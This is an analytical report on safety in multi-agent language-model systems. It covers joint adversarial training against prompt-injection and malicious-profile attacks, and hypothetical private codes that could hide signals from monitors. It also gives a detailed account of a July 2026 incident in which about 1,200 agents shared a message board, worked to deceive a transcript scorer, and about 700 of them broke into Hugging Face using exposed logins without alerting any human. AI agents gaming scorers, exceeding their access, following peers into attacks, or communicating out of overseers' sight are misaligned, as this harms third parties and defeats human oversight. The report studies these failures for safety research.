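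The training procedure compares each defender's reward with the average for all three. If two defenders earn 1.5 and the third earns −0.5, the average is about 0.83, so the update encourages what the first two did and discourages what the third did. If an attack fools all three equally, each reward equals the average and, by the published formula, the defenders learn nothing from that attack. This could be a serious gap for a team whose members start from similar models and so tend to make the same mistakes.

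### How much safer the trained team was

Pan and colleagues tested teams of three small Qwen2.5 models in a chain, in a tree where one agent summarizes the work of two others, and in a fully connected group. They attacked each arrangement by giving a randomly chosen agent a malicious profile, by inserting harmful prompts into messages between agents, or by tampering with the user's request. They used several sets of problems for the last two attacks, so each arrangement had seven tests.

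The table shows the average share of attacks that led to a harmful final output, calculated from their results for the 7-billion-parameter models. Challenger and Inspector are the two defences Huang and colleagues proposed for software teams.

| Team | Chain | Tree | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | 18.5% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| With Challenger | 13.2% | 22.7% | 22.1% |
| With Inspector | 4.8% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
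| Trained with attackers | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.3% |

The trained team did better than the same model with an Inspector in 19 of the 21 tests, and it didn't need an extra agent to read every message. Joint training can therefore make a language-model team much harder to misuse. GPT-4o-mini was about as safe without this training, so joint training isn't the only way to make a team safer, although GPT-4o-mini is a different model and may be more capable.

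The paper describes the gain as up to 18.33% but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. It equals the difference between 38.33%, the highest success rate the abstract gives for attacks on other teams, and 20%, a rate that attacks on the trained teams never reached. It also equals the reduction in one test of the smaller models, from 18.33% to zero. But Pan and colleagues also measured larger reductions, such as a fall from 42.57% to 0.27%.

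### A planted agent that may have refused its role

The malicious profile is the attack most like a deviant team member. It never led the fully connected 7B team to a harmful final output, but the planted agent rarely misbehaved, so this is weak evidence that the team can resist such a member. Pan and colleagues measured contagion, the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point, at only 2.58%. If one agent in three had always behaved maliciously, contagion would have been at least 33%. Even if the planted agent was responsible for all the unsafe behavior, it misbehaved in less than 8% of cases.

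If the count includes the planted agent, that agent nearly always behaved safely despite its malicious profile. It probably ran on one of the trained models, which had learned to refuse malicious instructions. Such refusals are useful protection against an attacker who can change only an agent's prompt. But they provide little evidence about whether honest members can resist a teammate that is actually malicious, for example because an attacker has replaced its model.

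The inserted messages are a better test of credulity, because they reach members that have no malicious profile. In the fully connected 7B teams, when the task was competition mathematics, training cut the share of successful attacks from 33.33% to 3.33%. Contagion fell much less, from 67.78% to 45.22%. Many agents still behaved unsafely at some point, but the team usually recovered before giving its final answer. (The paper's text says that contagion stayed below 35% in every setting, which its own table contradicts.)

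Pan and colleagues also compared joint training with training the defenders one at a time. The jointly trained team was 12% more robust to malicious profiles and up to 4% better at ordinary tasks. They attribute this to defenders learning to protect one another. But the robustness figure comes from the attack in which the planted agent may have refused its role, so joint training may instead have made each model harder to corrupt.

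### Were the attacks new to the defenders?

The paper doesn't describe using malicious profiles or altered messages in training, so these methods of attack may have been new to the teams. The content of the attacks may have been more familiar. The researchers took their test prompts from public collections such as JailbreakBench and their training requests from public datasets that they don't name, so some requests could appear in both.

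More importantly, none of the three test attacks adapted to the trained team. Pan and colleagues trained no new attacker against the finished defenders, whereas Li and colleagues did in their test with StarCraft Marines. The attacks' low success rates show that the training generalized to some attacks the defenders had not practised against, but a newly trained attacker might find weaknesses that these attacks missed.

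The tests also cover only harmful content. A team could pass all of them and still believe a saboteur that slipped a subtle bug into a program or argued for a wrong formula, because neither would look unsafe. Pan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the team's work separately from the attacks.

### Could private conventions return?

Language models trained together for a shared reward are in much the same position as the Hanabi agents that invented private codes. They are rewarded when the team succeeds, whether or not an outsider could understand their messages. Language models have less need to invent a language because they start with a public one, but training can still add a private meaning to an ordinary message.

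Suppose a programmer agent ends its reports with "done" slightly more often when its code is doubtful, and with "finished" when the code is sound. A tester that learns to check the code more carefully after "done" will catch more bugs, so the team's reward rises and training strengthens both habits. A new tester that hadn't trained with this programmer would miss the warning, even though it understood the words in the reports.

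Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Pan and colleagues do this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. The penalty discourages messages that the original model would hardly ever have written, such as strings of nonsense, but it does much less to prevent a code like the one above. If the original model used the two words equally often, always choosing the one that fits the code adds only ln 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence for each report, however long the report is.

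Such a code would affect two kinds of deviant differently. An outsider put in the programmer's place wouldn't know the code, which would make the team fragile, though the outsider's unusual reports might alert the tester. A hijacked programmer that kept its trained habits could write "finished" after faulty code and lead the tester to trust it and check less carefully.

Zhang describes a related problem in training. If the model that judges a team's work comes from the same family as the models it judges, they can drift together until its approval is only weak evidence of quality. He also describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text. Without any training, it performed 14.6% better than the systems it was compared with. A different model or a person monitoring the team probably couldn't read those messages, so a team can have a private channel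 even if its members never trained together.

None of this shows that jointly trained language models develop private codes. Jiang and colleagues tried two language models but never mixed them within a team, and Pan and colleagues don't report swapping members between training runs. Zhang's recommendations for evaluating these teams cover hostile messages and different team structures, but not unfamiliar partners. The closest issue he raises is team size. Moonshot AI reports training an orchestrator with up to 100 sub-agents and later running up to 300, and Zhang notes that researchers have hardly studied whether such training carries over to larger teams.

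Researchers could run the cross-play test from Hanabi by swapping one member between two teams trained separately from the same starting models. They could also have a separate model reword every message without changing its literal meaning, which would erase any code that relied on choosing between words like "done" and "finished". Rewording might slightly lower any team's score, so they would need to compare the drop with that of a team that had not trained together. Pan and colleagues already give each defender its own model, so they could try the swap after one more training run.

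## Many agents from one developer: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Most of the experiments so far placed one deviant member in a loyal team, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents deviated together. OpenAI was testing the agents separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

From the outside, the agents looked like a single attacker. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not at first know which model was behind them. Fortune (2026) quoted an employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The size of the group became public only on August 26, when two detailed reports appeared.

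METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is more independent than OpenAI's own technical report, which says more about how the company had trained the agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read this material, and OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication.

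Each agent had its own task and its own result, so they were not strictly a team, and the four scores used for teams don't apply. The agents cooperated with one another while deviating from what OpenAI wanted.

### What the message board spread

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

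On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

These agents were unusual. Many were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board, usually because their task was impossible. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents in the test ever used the board.

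Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They held these answers back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for cheating. They then worked mainly on deceiving this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face because they hoped its systems would contain information about how the scorer worked.

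On July 10, one agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early the next day, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent repeated the method and posted it. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

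| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents had an assignment, while nearly all expected something that could improve their own result. The board therefore seems to have spread a method among agents that already had the same aim. OpenAI names messages between agents as one reason the agents departed from their goal, but neither report gives the number that had been working honestly until they read the board.

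Agents could also turn to Hugging Face without others suggesting it. In May, during training, one agent couldn't find a file it needed, reasoned that Hugging Face might have it, and used an exposed login to look for it. But independent discovery can't easily explain the sudden rise in participation on July 11, because the rise followed the posting of a working method.

### A mistake the whole group accepted

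One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the work on deceiving the scorer. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to it. Other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

Some assignments required agents to risk their own results for the group. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep the promise, arguing that the information would help hundreds of others. The second agent added that the first had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the answer to its task and the scorer would disqualify it. The first agent decided to go ahead, but METR couldn't confirm that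 it ran the experiment.

The second argument was false. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer. The agents that sacrificed their runs acted against their own interests because of what other agents told them, which fits the definition of credulity. However, there is no sign that anyone was lying, and some agents had probably drawn the same wrong conclusion from the paper themselves.

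The agents did correct other mistakes on the board. Their working environments sometimes restarted unexpectedly, and one agent predicted when the next wave would come. Others quickly rejected the prediction when it proved wrong. An early theory that memory shortages caused the restarts also lost support as agents reported restarts without a shortage.

The agents could check those claims against what happened to them, but not claims about the scorer, because an agent shut down after submitting its answer and never reported its result. Hundreds of agents discussing the same paper had little more evidence about the scorer than one agent reading the paper alone.

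### Objections and silence

Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is unusually direct evidence that an agent was influenced by what the others were doing, not only by how useful their method was.

METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR doesn't say whether it told the others, so we don't know whether they would have listened. Another agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but continued to explore the company's systems.

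In at least one case, an agent's open objection stopped another agent's plan. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. Judging by the name in the transcript, the objector was the same agent that had found the exposed login details, and it did not object to breaking into a company's servers.

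The veto system didn't always give other agents a real chance to object. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also sometimes ignored requests to hold off on an action.

No agent alerted a human. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, while others reported their concerns to the board. The board was a poor authority to report to, because most of the agents on it were taking part in the attack.

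According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI reports that an alert on June 27 led staff to agents using an earlier message board, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### Copies of one model, with some training in collaboration

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR searched for agents that had used the board and found 1,074 copies of the internal model and 122 of Sol. METR doesn't compare how often each model's copies joined the attack, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If 5% of the 700 attackers were copies of Sol, then 35 of the 122 Sol copies joined, or 29%, compared with 62% of the internal model's copies.

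That difference is only a hint, because the two models may have had different budgets or started at different times. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, also gives 5% as Sol's share of the activity, which may differ from its share of the agents.

OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and OpenAI's leading models learn to delegate work through an official communication tool. During training, some agents improvised their own communication channels when this tool was unavailable, and training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. The more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became more common in one of the training runs behind the internal model.

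The agents therefore fall somewhere between a co-trained team and an ordinary group of language-model agents. They had learned that communicating with other agents could help, but neither report specifies whether they had trained as a fixed team for a shared reward. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the internal model's training from METR's report.

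The agents' communication suggests that copies can share habits without agreeing on them. New agents often understood terse messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. METR thinks this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also introduced personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently independently. The first mailbox stayed empty, but other agents copied the second. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board, so these conventions were not limited to one model.

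### Why copies may be persuaded together

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to accept or reject a message together, just as they tend to choose the same answer in a majority vote. This doesn't necessarily make the average agent easier to persuade.

Suppose that 100 agents read a message that has a 10% chance of persuading each of them. It persuades 10 agents on average, whether or not they are copies. If they decide independently, it will almost never persuade more than half. Now suppose that the agents all react identically to 30% of messages and independently to the rest. A message then has a 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% chance of persuading the whole group at once. If the agents see 50 unrelated messages of this kind, the chance that at least one persuades everyone is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. (All these figures are invented.)

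A group that constantly exchanges ideas is therefore likely to find one that appeals to most of its members. But the 90% participation rate doesn't prove that this happened in July, because agents that each decided independently, with a 90% chance of joining, would produce the same rate. To measure how strongly the agents' decisions were linked, researchers would need to know how many agents acted on each of many different messages. Neither report gives these counts or compares how often copies of one model make the same mistakes with how often different models do.

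There was also no control group, such as the same agents working on the same tasks without a message board. OpenAI deactivated the internal model after the incident, so METR couldn't run it under other conditions.

Besides their weights, the agents also shared similar instructions, tasks from the same test, and the paper that misled them about the scorer. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym.

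In METR's own investigation, two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made similar misjudgments. An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The copy that summarized the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have exaggerated the problem, because the agent had received approval from the board. This is a reason to be careful about using a model to monitor its own copies, though one example can't establish that shared weights were the cause.

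OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through channels they can't verify. This training may help against misleading messages, but it may not stop agents from using a method that works. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. Mixing models in one group might therefore not have prevented a working method from spreading.
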